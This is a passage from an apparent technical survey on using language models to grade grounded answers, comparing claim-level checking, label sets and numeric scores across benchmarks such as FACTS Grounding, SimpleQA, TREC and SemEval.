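FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, has 1,719 requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Its rule is stricter than FActScore's: an answer passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. An answer with seven supported claims and one unsupported claim scores zero, just as one with eight unsupported claims does. The score therefore doesn't show what proportion of the claims is supported, but the grader can still check each claim separately before giving its verdict.

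Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether checking each sentence separately helps in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. They ran three graders on about 400 answers that people had labelled. With one prompt, the grader thought step by step and then gave a verdict on the whole answer. With another, it labelled each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support (a greeting, for example), and gave a short reason and, where possible, an excerpt from the document.

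| Grader | Faulty answers passed, whole answer | Faulty answers passed, by sentence | Sound answers failed, whole answer | Sound answers failed, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 32% | 1% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% | 56% | 4% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 34% | 7% | 35% |

With the whole-answer prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini passed nearly every answer. All three graders caught far more faulty answers when they checked each sentence separately. GPT-4o's plain accuracy fell from 85% to 81%, because most of the answers were sound and it now failed more of them, but its balanced accuracy rose from 53% to 75%. This is the strongest evidence for checking an answer in parts, because each model was compared with itself.

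Some of the improvement came from a strict instruction in the table's sentence prompt to treat a sentence as unsupported unless the evidence was indisputable. GPT-4o passed 53% of faulty answers with a similar prompt that lacked this instruction, so checking each sentence separately and looking for excerpts seem to account for roughly two-thirds of the drop from 94% to 32%.

Failing an answer for one bad claim should produce more false alarms than averaging the claims. If a checker wrongly rejects a share $e$ of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will fail a sound answer with $n$ claims with probability $1-(1-e)^n$. For eight claims and an error rate of 2%, that is 15%. Averaging the claims, as FActScore does, would lower the same answer's score by only two percentage points on average.

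*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes the current version, FACTS Grounding v2, which keeps the requests but changes the graders to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly modifies the prompt. On 320 answers with human labels, both graders scored about 65 out of 100 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 for sound answers and the F1 for faulty ones. The published rates imply that Gemini caught 33 of 68 faulty answers and wrongly failed 42 of 252 sound ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly failed 69. A grader that passed every answer would have been right 79% of the time, more often than either model. Newer models may well do better, but the benchmark's published scores come from these two.

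### Tracking gradual damage

If the proportion is informative, it should fall steadily as an answer gets worse. Gharsallah and colleagues tested this on 100 questions from Google's Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. A language model paraphrased each correct answer and then added errors in four rounds, keeping the earlier errors each time. In one answer, the date of the Declaration of Independence changes from July 4, 1776 to August 5, 1776 and then to August 5, 1781, and in the last round the colonies gain independence from Spain instead of Britain.

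Six open models graded the resulting 500 answers from 1 to 5 with a single prompt. Two other methods split each answer into claims. One was the RAGAS factual correctness score with GPT-4o-mini. The other used an open model to split the answer and a small classifier to check the claims. The classifier had been trained for natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text follows from another. Scores should fall as damage rises, so a correlation of −1 between the two would be perfect.

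| Method | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, six models | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Open model plus classifier, two models | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.96 and −0.94 |

Llama 3.3 70B was used in both approaches, so it gives the fairest comparison. Its Pearson correlation was −0.74 with the single prompt and −0.83 when it only split the answers and the classifier checked them.

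The test favours claim-checking in one respect, because each round corrupts more facts, so the damage is close to a count of false claims, which is what a proportion measures. A grade from 1 to 5 is also coarser. But the number of false claims can be a poor guide to whether an answer is useful. For example, after three rounds, the answer to a question about who breaks a tie in the US Senate gives the wrong section of the Constitution, the wrong dates and the wrong number of tie-breaking votes, but still correctly names the vice president. A grader that took off only a little for those errors would look insensitive in this test, though the person asking might agree with the grade.

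All of these graders also had a reference answer rather than a passage. The experiments date from 2025 and included no frontier model among the single-prompt graders. They show that splitting answers into claims helped the mid-sized models of that time detect how much of an answer was wrong. It is unclear how much this would help a current frontier model.

### Where splitting goes wrong

A claim-level score can be no better than the list of claims. Lewis and colleagues found this out with the remote-support answer, which GPT-4o had written as an introductory line and five numbered steps. FActScore's original procedure first cuts an answer into sentences and then extracts claims from each sentence. Applied to the numbered list, it produced 19 claims, including these:

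- "The number for the contact center is 1."
- "The PIN number is 5."
- "The steps for accessing support are not provided in the sentence."

The first two probably arose because the sentence splitter detached the list numbers from their steps. The third arose because the model received the introductory line without the list after it. The checker marked these three and at least four others false, so the answer could score no higher than 12/19, or 0.63. When the model extracted claims from the whole answer at once, it produced eight sensible ones, such as "In the Support section, you need to select Remote Management."

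This error would have distorted the television study's results, because some systems write more lists than others. GPT-4o and the model trained on its synthetic answers used the most lists and headings, and would have lost points for their layout. Lewis and colleagues removed the sentence-splitting step before computing the FActScores they report. Another team that looked only at the averages could easily miss the problem.

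Splitting also discards the relations between claims. If the remote-support answer gave its steps in the wrong order, splitting it would produce much the same eight claims, and the passage would still support them, but a customer who followed the steps would get stuck.

The proportion is also easy to inflate. An answer with seven supported claims out of eight scores 0.875, and adding two trivial supported claims raises that to 0.9 without correcting the unsupported one. Gharsallah and colleagues cite earlier work in which empty phrases such as "the document discusses" raised the scores from some specialised checkers, though prompted language models were less affected.

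Checking each claim separately also costs more. Of the nine calls needed to check the remote-support answer, eight include the passage. The documents in FACTS Grounding average 2,500 tokens, so eight separate checks would mean reading about 20,000 tokens to grade one answer. A small specialised checker costs less. MiniCheck, which has 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy on a standard test at roughly one four-hundredth of the cost. The sentence prompt from FACTS Grounding is another compromise, because the grader labels every sentence in a single call.

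### What the list of claims leaves out

Even with perfect splitting and checking, this method would miss incomplete answers, like the Motion Lighting one, because the formula covers only the claims in the answer. It also misses bad wording, because the model that extracts the claims rewrites them as clean sentences before they are checked. For example, "The TV smells of plastic is normal" becomes "The smell of plastic is normal".

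TREC's 2025 results show how far support and completeness can diverge. Upadhyay and colleagues measured completeness with "nuggets", short statements of what a good answer should contain, drawn from the relevant documents. Models proposed the nuggets, and NIST's assessors edited them, mapped them to parts of the question, and decided which ones each answer contained. A part of the question counted as covered if the answer fully stated at least one of that part's nuggets.

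| System | Support (weighted recall) | Parts of the question covered |
|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.70 |

The system no-llm-refined had the best support score of any system but the worst coverage of the 20 that the assessors graded for coverage. A developer who looked only at support would have chosen it, even though it left most of the question unanswered. Kun-Third had the best coverage, but its citations supported barely a third of what it wrote.

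Nuggets reverse the direction of the check. If $N$ is the list of nuggets for a question, coverage in its simplest form is

$$r(a,N)=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n\,\in\,N}\mathbb{1}[a\models n]$$

so the answer now has to support the nugget, where before the passage had to support the claim. The list has to come from somewhere, though. TREC had assessors to edit it, whereas a company with a manual would have to let a model decide what each answer should contain, which brings back the undefined "important" in the six-label prompt. Automatic checking of nuggets is also lenient. When GPT-4.1 decided which of the edited nuggets an answer contained, coverage for no-llm-refined rose from 0.16 to 0.30.

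FACTS Grounding takes less work because it adds only one label for the whole answer. Using a second prompt, the graders decide whether the answer addresses the request at all, and an answer that doesn't is counted as a failure. In one example, a user asks why revenue fell in the third quarter, and the answer, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue," is fully supported but useless. In the first version, this check lowered scores by 1 to 5%. The graders were worse at it than at checking support, with a macro-F1 of 55 to 61 compared with about 70, though on different test sets. The check also targets only evasive answers, so an answer that covers most of the request but skips a step would probably pass.

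A fuller combination would check each claim against the passage, then grade the original answer for completeness and wording. It would need a rule for turning the results into one label, such as "hallucination" if any claim fails, otherwise "partial" if something important is missing, otherwise "disfluent" if the wording is poor. It would also have to identify refusals first, because *FActScore* can give an appropriate refusal a low score. The rewriter would receive the failed claims along with the label and could fix several faults in one pass.

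Testing such a grader would require human labels for claims as well as for answers. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected similar labels in *GRACE* for chains of reasoning about a supplied text. Annotators marked each of 2,044 steps as supported or not and gave every unsupported step an error category. Kappa between annotators was 0.82 for support and 0.75 for the category, even though the test set consisted of cases on which automatic graders had disagreed. Trained people can evidently identify the type of error in a single step quite consistently. The final answer still needs its own check, because 49.5% of the chains with at least one unsupported step ended in the right answer.

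## Fewer labels, or a score instead

Checking claims separately requires the grader to make more judgments about each answer. Many designers instead have it make as few judgments as possible, or have it give a score that they can average.

The case for fewer labels, or a score instead, starts with the number of pairs of labels a grader can mix up. With $k$ labels there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so two labels make one pair, three make three and six make 15. Each pair needs a rule for borderline answers, and each label needs enough human-labelled examples to test it. Most of that work seems wasted if a developer only wants to know whether a new version of a system is better than the old one.

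Merging labels can't lower raw agreement, because two graders who chose the same label still agree after the merge. For example, if TREC's "partial support" counted as "no support", GPT-4o's agreement with the assessors would rise from 56% to 74%, and kappa from 0.33 to 0.47.

The argument for using a score instead of labels is that errors can cancel out. If a grader gives one answer 0.1 too much and another 0.1 too little, their average is still right. This works only if the scores aren't consistently too high or too low, and that condition turns out to be the weak point of the argument.

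### Five labels for student answers

The trade-off is older than language-model graders. Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013), in *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, ran a competition in which nine teams built programs to grade students' short answers to science questions against a reference answer. There were five labels:

- "correct", for a complete paraphrase of the reference answer
- "partially correct incomplete", for an answer with some of the information
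- "contradictory", for an answer that contradicts the reference
- "irrelevant", for an answer about the subject that lacks the necessary information
- "non-domain", for replies such as "I don't know" or "you are stupid"

According to the competition's *Call for Participation*, posted to the Corpora-List mailing list, the organisers chose labels over numerical scores because a tutoring program must identify what is wrong with an answer before it can give useful feedback. Lewis and colleagues' rewriter needed labels for much the same reason.

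The organisers also merged the labels automatically. The three-label version kept "correct" and "contradictory" and combined the rest as "incorrect", and the two-label version had only "correct" and "incorrect". The table gives the average F1 across labels on answers about basic electricity, for ETS2, one of the strongest entries, and for a simple program based on word overlap.

| | Five labels | Three labels | Two labels |
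|---|---|---|---|
| ETS2, questions seen in training | 0.619 | 0.710 | 0.833 |
| Word overlap, questions seen in training | 0.424 | 0.552 | 0.788 |
| ETS2, new questions | 0.552 | 0.585 | 0.702 |
| Word overlap, new questions | 0.414 | 0.477 | 0.725 |

ETS2 did better with fewer labels, but word overlap improved even more. On new questions with two labels, none of the nine teams beat word overlap. Much of the improvement therefore came from the task getting easier, and a high score on a two-label task may be weak evidence of a good grader.

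Some labels in the five-label version were rare, which caused a problem of its own. Only 23 test answers in the competition's other collection were "non-domain", so Dzikovska and colleagues left that label out when averaging F1 on each of that collection's test sets. The six-label prompt could easily have the same problem, since disfluent answers were also rare in the television study.

The five labels are still in use. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) uses them to test 17 open models as graders.

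### SimpleQA's three grades

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, each with one reference answer. A ChatGPT grader marks each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". As defined in the paper, these grades need only two decisions:

1. Does the answer contradict the reference answer? If it does, it is incorrect, however much it hedges.
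2. If not, does it contain the whole reference answer? If it does, it is correct. Otherwise it is not attempted.

A partial answer should therefore count as not attempted unless it contradicts something. The worked examples in the grader's prompt are less clear. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, the answer "Malia" alone is incorrect, but naming Malia and saying you don't know the other name counts as not attempted. Perhaps the first answer is incorrect because it implies that he has only one child.

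Later versions of the prompt move this boundary. In *Cortex* (2026), incomplete answers count as incorrect, and "not attempted" covers refusals and answers too vague to make a factual claim. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test, reports that the original grader chose "not attempted" too often. Its revised prompt includes counter-examples in which irrelevant answers, garbled text and invented excuses are graded "incorrect", and this raised agreement to 97.58%. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes grading each answer ten times with the grader's randomness increased. Even with only three labels, several recurring kinds of answer received different grades on different runs, sometimes over whether the answer was correct and sometimes over whether it was an attempt at all.

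Still, the original grader seems to have been accurate on most answers. Wei and colleagues read 100 answers with each grade and disagreed with the grader on two of the 300. To check the questions themselves, they also had a person answer 1,000 of them. The grader marked 56 of those answers incorrect, but 15 of the 56 were right. Nearly all of this person's answers were correct, and when wrong answers are rare, false alarms make up a larger share of the answers marked incorrect.

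*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) reports some of the highest agreement with human labels. GPT-5 graded one-sentence answers, and a human annotator labelled 50 answers from each model for each type of question.

| Type of question | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Correct, incorrect, refused | 98.0% |
| Several correct answers, any of which will do | Correct, incorrect, refused | 99.3% |
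| Too ambiguous to answer | Asked for clarification, answered | 100% |

The last figure is the least impressive because the five models asked for clarification on between 0% and 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, so a grader that always chose "answered" would have agreed with the annotator almost every time. The other two figures are better evidence, but the models never refused those questions, so the grader had only two labels to choose between. The grader was also given the correct answers, so these figures are only weak evidence about grading against a page of a manual.

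### Scales

RAGAS, the evaluation toolkit whose claim-based scores appeared earlier, also has an "answer accuracy" score that does not split the answer. As defined in Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics*, the grader gives 4 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer, 2 if it matches partly, and 0 if it is inaccurate or addresses a different question. A second prompt presents the two answers in the opposite order, in case the order affects the grade. The final score is

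$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S_1}{4}+\frac{S_2}{4}\right)$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two grades. Averaging hides some information here. A final score of 0.5 can mean that both prompts found a partial match, or that one found a perfect match and the other found none.

This scale can work well. In *Judge's Verdict*, the best-agreeing grader had an average kappa of 0.813 with the human annotators, slightly above the average between two annotators. But graders do not always keep to the scale. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.llm.models.llm_judge*, which implements the same score, also accepts 1 and 3, with a comment that language models don't always follow instructions. The code checks for a 4 anywhere in the reply before it checks for lower digits, so "2 out of 4" would get full marks.

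A finer scale has more boundaries, and they can be vaguer than those between named faults. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested a five-point grader that gives 0.75 to a mostly satisfactory answer "with a limited defect" and 0.5 to one with useful content but "clear deficiencies". The line between those two scores seems no easier to draw than the one between "partial" and "hallucinated".

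*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found that the choice of scale also affects how closely models agree with people. Agreement was usually best on a scale from 0 to 5. Panels of people and panels of models were each highly consistent on every scale, but agreement between the two groups was lower.

The next table compares these schemes against the faults in the six-label prompt. Some entries are judgement calls because the published definitions do not cover every case.

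| Fault | SimpleQA | SemEval, five labels | RAGAS answer accuracy | Five-point score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | Incorrect or not attempted | Partially correct | 2 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Answer not available, if the answer is a refusal | Not attempted | Non-domain | Usually 0 | Usually 0 |
| Disfluent | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Hallucination that contradicts the reference | Incorrect | Contradictory | 0 or 2 | Below 1 |
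| Hallucination that is true but not in the reference | Correct | Usually correct | 2 or 4 | Usually 1 |
| Other, such as an answer off the subject | Incorrect or not attempted | Irrelevant | 0 | 0 |

All four schemes ignore bad wording, which a developer could check separately. The more serious problem for a company with a manual is that true details the manual doesn't support mostly pass. The schemes compare answers with a reference answer, so they come closer to testing whether an answer is factually correct than whether the manual supports it.

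### A category or a number

Feng and colleagues compared graders that assign an error label with graders that assign a score. They judged each grader by whether it would lead a developer to the right decision, which is a more useful test than agreement alone.

The decision is how to set an answering system's confidence, the probability that its answer is right. A developer can use that probability to withhold doubtful answers. Feng and colleagues considered four rules for setting it: the system's own stated confidence, two standard ways of recalibrating it (Platt and isotonic), and one constant probability for every answer. The developer keeps the rule with the lowest Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). A grader supplies the outcomes, so its mistakes can lead the developer to choose the wrong rule.

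For two rules $a$ and $b$, let $\Delta_s$ be the Brier score of $a$ minus that of $b$ according to the grader, and $\Delta_Y$ the same difference according to human labels. Then

$$\Delta_s-\Delta_Y=-2\sum_i w_i\,(p_{ai}-p_{bi})(s_i-Y_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of answer $i$, $p_{ai}$ and $p_{bi}$ are the probabilities that the two rules give it, $s_i$ is the grader's score and $Y_i$ is the human label. Each grading error counts in proportion to how far the two rules disagree about that answer.

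In one of their cases, exact match gives 0 to a correct answer, an error of −1. The isotonic rule had put the answer's chance of being correct at 0.72, and the system's own confidence was 1.00, a gap of −0.28. The term is −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, times the answer's weight. A negative value favours the isotonic rule, so the grader's mistake rewards the rule that gave the correct answer a lower probability.

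Feng and colleagues split each error into a systematic part, which recurs every time the model grades the same answer, and a random part. The formula shows that averaging $R$ independent runs divides the spread of the random part by $\sqrt{R}$ but leaves the systematic part unchanged.

They then counted how often the systematic part went in the opposite direction from the human preference between two rules. Six pairs of rules and eight groups of answers gave 48 combinations, and they ran each grader with two models.

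| Grader | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | MiniMax M3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point score | 29 of 48 | 21 of 48 |
| Direct score from 0 to 1 | 20 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Error category, scored by a fixed table | 4 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| Form that counts items, scored by a program | 4 of 48 | 15 of 48 |

The five-point grader's errors pushed the wrong way about half the time. The grader that only picked an error category did far better with both models, probably because a fixed table gives the same fault the same mark every time, whereas a five-point grader has to judge how serious each fault is every time. The form that counts items did well with only one of the models, so having a program do the arithmetic is evidently not enough.

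This is some evidence against replacing the labels with a number, since the best grader in the comparison names faults and a table supplies the number. But the count is weaker evidence than 48 combinations suggest, because the groups overlap (one contains the same answers as six of the others combined) and Feng and colleagues present the counts as a description of the errors, not a test. Errors that push the wrong way also do not always change the decision. On the pooled pilot answers, every language-model grader still led to the same rule as the human labels.

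Another of their findings supports having fewer labels. They ran four earlier graders twice on up to 427 answers. "Cannot judge" and in-between labels such as "partial" changed most often between runs. Decisions between correct and incorrect, or between answering and not answering, were far more stable. Of the answers labelled "cannot judge", 79% to 89% were correct.

They responded by keeping the in-between labels and giving similar scores to labels that are easy to confuse. Their final grader, *FactForm*, fills in a form with five multiple-choice fields, starting with whether the answer commits to anything and how it compares with the reference answers. If the answer doesn't match any of them, the grader consults a short note drawn from Wikipedia. A program then looks up the score. For example, if the note doesn't settle the matter, an answer less precise than the reference gets 0.85 and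 a partial one gets 0.6. The grader's own estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct makes up a tenth of the final score.

The test used new general-knowledge answers, of which 384 had a human label of correct or incorrect. Balanced error is the average of two figures, the marks that correct answers wrongly lose and the marks that incorrect answers wrongly gain. The ranking column gives the chance that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one, with ties counting as half.

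| Grader (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | Balanced error | Ranking | Average change between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 0.112 | 0.894 | 0.0183 |
| Direct score from 0 to 1 | 0.116 | 0.921 | 0.0159 |
| Five-point score | 0.116 | 0.930 | 0.0206 |
| *FactForm* | 0.077 | 0.985 | 0.0136 |

Grading with two labels is about as accurate as grading with a score. Scores rank answers better, which helps in sending the most doubtful ones to a person. *FactForm* did better than both while making more judgments about each answer.

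Some of the label-based grader's lead comes from the Wikipedia note, which lowered the other graders' errors to between 0.095 and 0.097. To isolate the effect of the output format, Feng and colleagues gave the grader the same evidence and rules but had it return only a probability, and the error was 0.092. The exact values in the score table hardly mattered, since 729 alternative tables gave errors between 0.073 and 0.081.

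The advantage depends on the model and the references. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, *FactForm* had an error of 0.071 on the answers that every grader scored, against 0.050 to 0.051 for the simpler graders, though the differences could be due to chance. When the two models filled in the form differently, scores could jump from near 0 to near 1, and 4.4% of answers accounted for 93% of the total difference between the models. On answers labeled correct in the dataset, the two-label DeepSeek grader had a lower error, 0.192 against 0.244. The simple grader may be enough where good reference answers exist, and it costs about a quarter as much.

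### From labels to a pass rate

A developer who uses many labels can still report a single number. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a label grader with a field called "labels", which lists everything the grader may choose, and another called "passing_labels", which lists those that count as a pass. If $L_{\text{pass}}$ is the set of passing labels, the pass rate for $n$ answers is

$$\text{pass rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\ell_i\in L_{\text{pass}}]$$

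where $\ell_i$ is the label of answer $i$. The untuned model in the television study had 75 good answers out of 100, one disfluent and six partial. Its pass rate is 75% if only "good" passes, 76% if "disfluent" passes too, and 82% if "partial" also does.

The formula counters part of the case for fewer labels. If only "good" passes, a grader that confuses "partial" with "hallucinated" sends the answer to the wrong repair but leaves the pass rate unchanged. Of the 15 pairs of labels a grader could confuse, only the five that include "good" can affect the pass rate. A developer can also merge labels after grading, but can't recover a distinction the grader never recorded. The remaining risk is that a longer list makes the grader worse at recognising good answers.

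Changing which labels count as a pass can also reverse a ranking. The first column of figures in this table comes from Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA results, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Model | "Correct" passes | "Correct" and "not attempted" pass | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 51.9% | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 39.2% | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 63.9% | −7.2 |
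| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 80.7% | −13.6 |

Claude 3 Sonnet goes from last to first because it left 75% of the questions unattempted. Neither pass rate seems fair, since an honest "I don't know" counts the same as a false answer in one and the same as a true answer in the other.

The last column avoids this by scoring "correct" as 1, "not attempted" as 0 and "incorrect" as −1. Wei and colleagues suggest a penalty like this for incorrect answers and let the developer choose its size. With a penalty of 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are correct, and none of the models they tested came close to that.

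They also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It needs no penalty, but they warn that it rewards guessing, because a guess always raises the expected score if the model is at least 50% sure. Their formula implies a lower threshold of about half the model's current F-score, so GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4%, would gain from guessing whenever it was more than about 19% sure.

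Merging labels can also change what they mean. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people and a model checked sentences written by Gemini, labeling each one "accurate", "inaccurate", "unsupported", "disputed" or "doesn't require attribution". The analysis counted every label except "accurate" as inaccurate, even for sentences that need no source. In FACTS Grounding, a sentence that needs no support cannot make an answer fail. A polite closing line could lower the accuracy figure in the first study but have no effect in the second, even if graders in both gave it the same label.

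## Whether the labels can be told apart

A list of error labels is useful only if different graders would usually give the same answer the same label. Nobody seems to have tested this for the six-label prompt's list. The closest thing to such a test is the human evaluation in the television study, which used a similar list of eight labels.

### Three annotators and eight categories

Lewis and colleagues collected 100 answers from each of seven models. Half of the questions were ordinary ones about the television, and half came from community forums, where people often ask about things the manual doesn't cover. Three annotators labelled all 700 answers. Their list kept five of the prompt's labels, replaced "answer not available" with separate labels for proper and improper refusals, and added "non-answer" for replies that don't answer the question.

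This table adds up the final labels for all seven models.

| Label | Ordinary questions | Forum questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 302 | 79 | 381 |
| Proper refusal | 6 | 166 | 172 |
| Hallucinated | 20 | 51 | 71 |
| Other | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Partial | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Disfluent | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Improper refusal | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Non-answer | 0 | 2 | 2 |

All three annotators agreed on 63.14% of answers, and two of the three agreed on another 36.43%. On average, then, two annotators gave the same label about 75% of the time, much higher than the rate of about 34% that the alpha of 0.625 implies for random labelling.

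The paper gives a single alpha for all eight labels, and it would help to know which ones the annotators disagreed about. If they mostly differed over "good" and "partial", a clearer definition of "important" might fix the problem. Frequent disagreement over "good" and "hallucinated" would be more worrying. The instructions to label anything "iffy" and to catch even minor errors may have added to the disagreement, because people differ on what counts as minor.

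When the annotators chose three different labels, the answer got the most severe one. The ranking, from most to least severe, was hallucinated, non-answer, partial, improper refusal, disfluent and other. It was meant to give priority to hallucinations and other errors of content, but it decided only about 3 of the 700 answers. A majority vote settled the other 255 or so disputed answers. A single vote for "hallucinated" therefore decides the label if the other two votes are "good" and "partial", but not if both are "good". The ranking also puts "other" last, although nobody can say in advance how serious an undefined fault is.

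The paper describes one label per answer, but the annotators' tutorial called for "one or more". Lewis and colleagues do not explain how they reduced several labels to one. If one annotator wrote "hallucinated" and "disfluent" and another wrote only "hallucinated", it is unclear whether that counted as agreement.

### Three answers to a two-part question

One of the tutorial's examples shows how small the differences between labels can be. A customer asks whether the television has an antenna output and whether it has a VESA hole pattern, the standard arrangement of screw holes for wall mounts. The passage says that you can connect an antenna cable but doesn't mention the holes.

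| Answer, in short | Label in the tutorial |
|---|---|
| It has an antenna output and a VESA hole pattern | Hallucinated |
| It has an antenna output | Partial |
| It has an antenna output, but this section doesn't mention VESA holes | Proper refusal |

All three answers treat the antenna the same way, so the label depends entirely on how they handle the holes. The tutorial's labels are sensible, but an annotator could defend others. The third answer deals with only half of the question, so "partial" would fit it too. The second also leaves out half of the question, but the manual couldn't have supplied the missing part, so the answer meets only half of the prompt's definition of "partial".

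A strict annotator could label all three answers hallucinated. They say the television has an output, but the passage describes plugging an antenna cable into the television, which requires an input. The tutorial doesn't count this as an error, presumably because the customer meant the antenna socket.

The choice of label affects the repair. The label "partial" is an instruction to add what is missing, but the passage contains nothing more about the holes. The rewriter should say so, as in the third answer. A rewriter that took the label literally might instead invent a hole pattern, as in the first answer.

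### One label or several

Faults overlap because an answer can fail on any combination of support, completeness and wording. For example, "The TV smells of plastic is normal and will go away in two days" is ungrammatical, and the "two days" is also unsupported if the manual gives no time limit. Two graders could notice both faults and still choose different labels, which would count as a full disagreement when calculating alpha.

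A precedence rule is the simplest solution. The grader looks for faults in a fixed order and reports the first one it finds, so two graders who see the same faults will choose the same label. The drawback is that the label counts become harder to interpret. Suppose a share $h$ of answers is hallucinated, a share $d$ is disfluent, and the two faults occur independently. If hallucination takes precedence, the share labelled disfluent is

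$$d\,(1-h)$$

When 20% of answers contain hallucinations and 20% are disfluent, the grader labels 16% of answers disfluent. If a new version of the system halves the hallucinations, that figure rises to 18%. A developer could easily conclude that the new version writes less fluently, even though its fluency hasn't changed.

Separate yes-or-no labels avoid this problem. The grader answers "Is anything unsupported?", "Is anything missing?" and "Is it badly worded?" independently, and researchers can measure agreement on each. A developer who needs a single label can apply a precedence rule afterwards. The extra work falls mainly on human annotators, since a language model can return several verdicts in one reply. Yes-or-no labels seem clearly better for measuring a system. A single label with a precedence rule is probably enough for a rewriter if the explanation mentions the other faults.

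Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, told their annotators to skip answers with several faults because these would make the comparison ambiguous. They then had GPT-4o describe the most important fault in each of the remaining 297 answers, without a list to choose from. Another model compared these descriptions with the annotators' and counted 66.3% as matches. On a small sample of such comparisons, that model agreed with a person 85 to 90% of the time. The match rate would probably have been lower with the skipped answers included.

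### Which labels models confuse

Models can be poor at naming the type of error even when every answer they are given contains one. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) gave six open models 251 chatbot answers that annotators had marked as hallucinated. The models only had to classify each answer as conflicting with the user's request, the earlier conversation or the facts. Their weighted F1, which averages the F1 for the three types in proportion to how common they are, ranged from 17.04% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 69.92% for Gemma-3-27B.

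Two of the six models scored worse than a grader that always chose the most common error type. That grader would score about 48%, since 157 of the 251 answers conflicted with the facts. One of the two models was Qwen-3-32B, which was the best of the six at detecting hallucinations, so detecting a fault and naming it are evidently different skills.

The categories may be part of the problem. In one example, a user asks how to make a drug and the chatbot describes the drug's effects instead. Ren and colleagues call this a hallucination that conflicts with the request, but the annotators in the television study would probably have called it a non-answer. The paper doesn't report how well people agreed on the types. Their agreement on whether an answer was hallucinated at all was only moderate (0.591 on a version of kappa for several raters). The models had no reference passage, and all of them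 date from 2025 or earlier.

Pham and colleagues tested newer models on reasoning steps about a supplied text. Each model labeled every step as supported or unsupported, and assigned one of four error categories to each step it labeled unsupported. The first column gives the F1 for finding unsupported steps, and the second gives the average F1 across the four categories.

| Grader | Finding unsupported steps | Naming the error |
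|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on labelled examples | 71.2 | 61.2 |

Every model scored lower on naming the error. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because there are more ways to be wrong with four categories than with two. The test steps were also unusually hard. Models released since then may do better.

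In the last two rows, training more than doubled the small model's score for naming errors and took it past GPT-5.4. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be learning the boundaries between categories, which examples can teach. The six-label prompt has no example of a hallucinated, disfluent or "other" answer.

To test a prompt with no labels, which bears on the case for using fewer, Pham and colleagues removed the list of categories and asked only whether each step was supported. Gemma 4 31B's F1 for finding unsupported steps fell from 77.5 to 68.8, and Qwen3.5 27B's fell from 74.6 to 68.7. In this test, the list helped the graders make the basic decision rather than distracting them from it. Perhaps the definitions helped more than the act of choosing a category, because they tell the grader what kinds of error to look for. A developer who needs only a pass rate may therefore do better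 with a prompt that describes the kinds of error.

The label "incomplete" caused many of the grading errors in another recent study. *RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots remember long conversations. The graders compared each answer with a reference answer and labeled it wrong, incomplete, correct, or correct with unsupported extra details. POLLUX, a model trained for grading in Russian, graded the Russian answers, and DeepSeek-R1 graded the English ones. A linguist then reviewed cases in which the grader's label differed from the human one.

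| Error | POLLUX | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer labelled incomplete | 19 | 9 |
| Correct answer with extra details labelled incomplete | 13 | 1 |
| Wrong answer labelled incomplete | 9 | 30 |
| Incomplete answer given another label | 0 | 4 |
| All other errors | 36 | 52 |
| Total | 77 | 96 |

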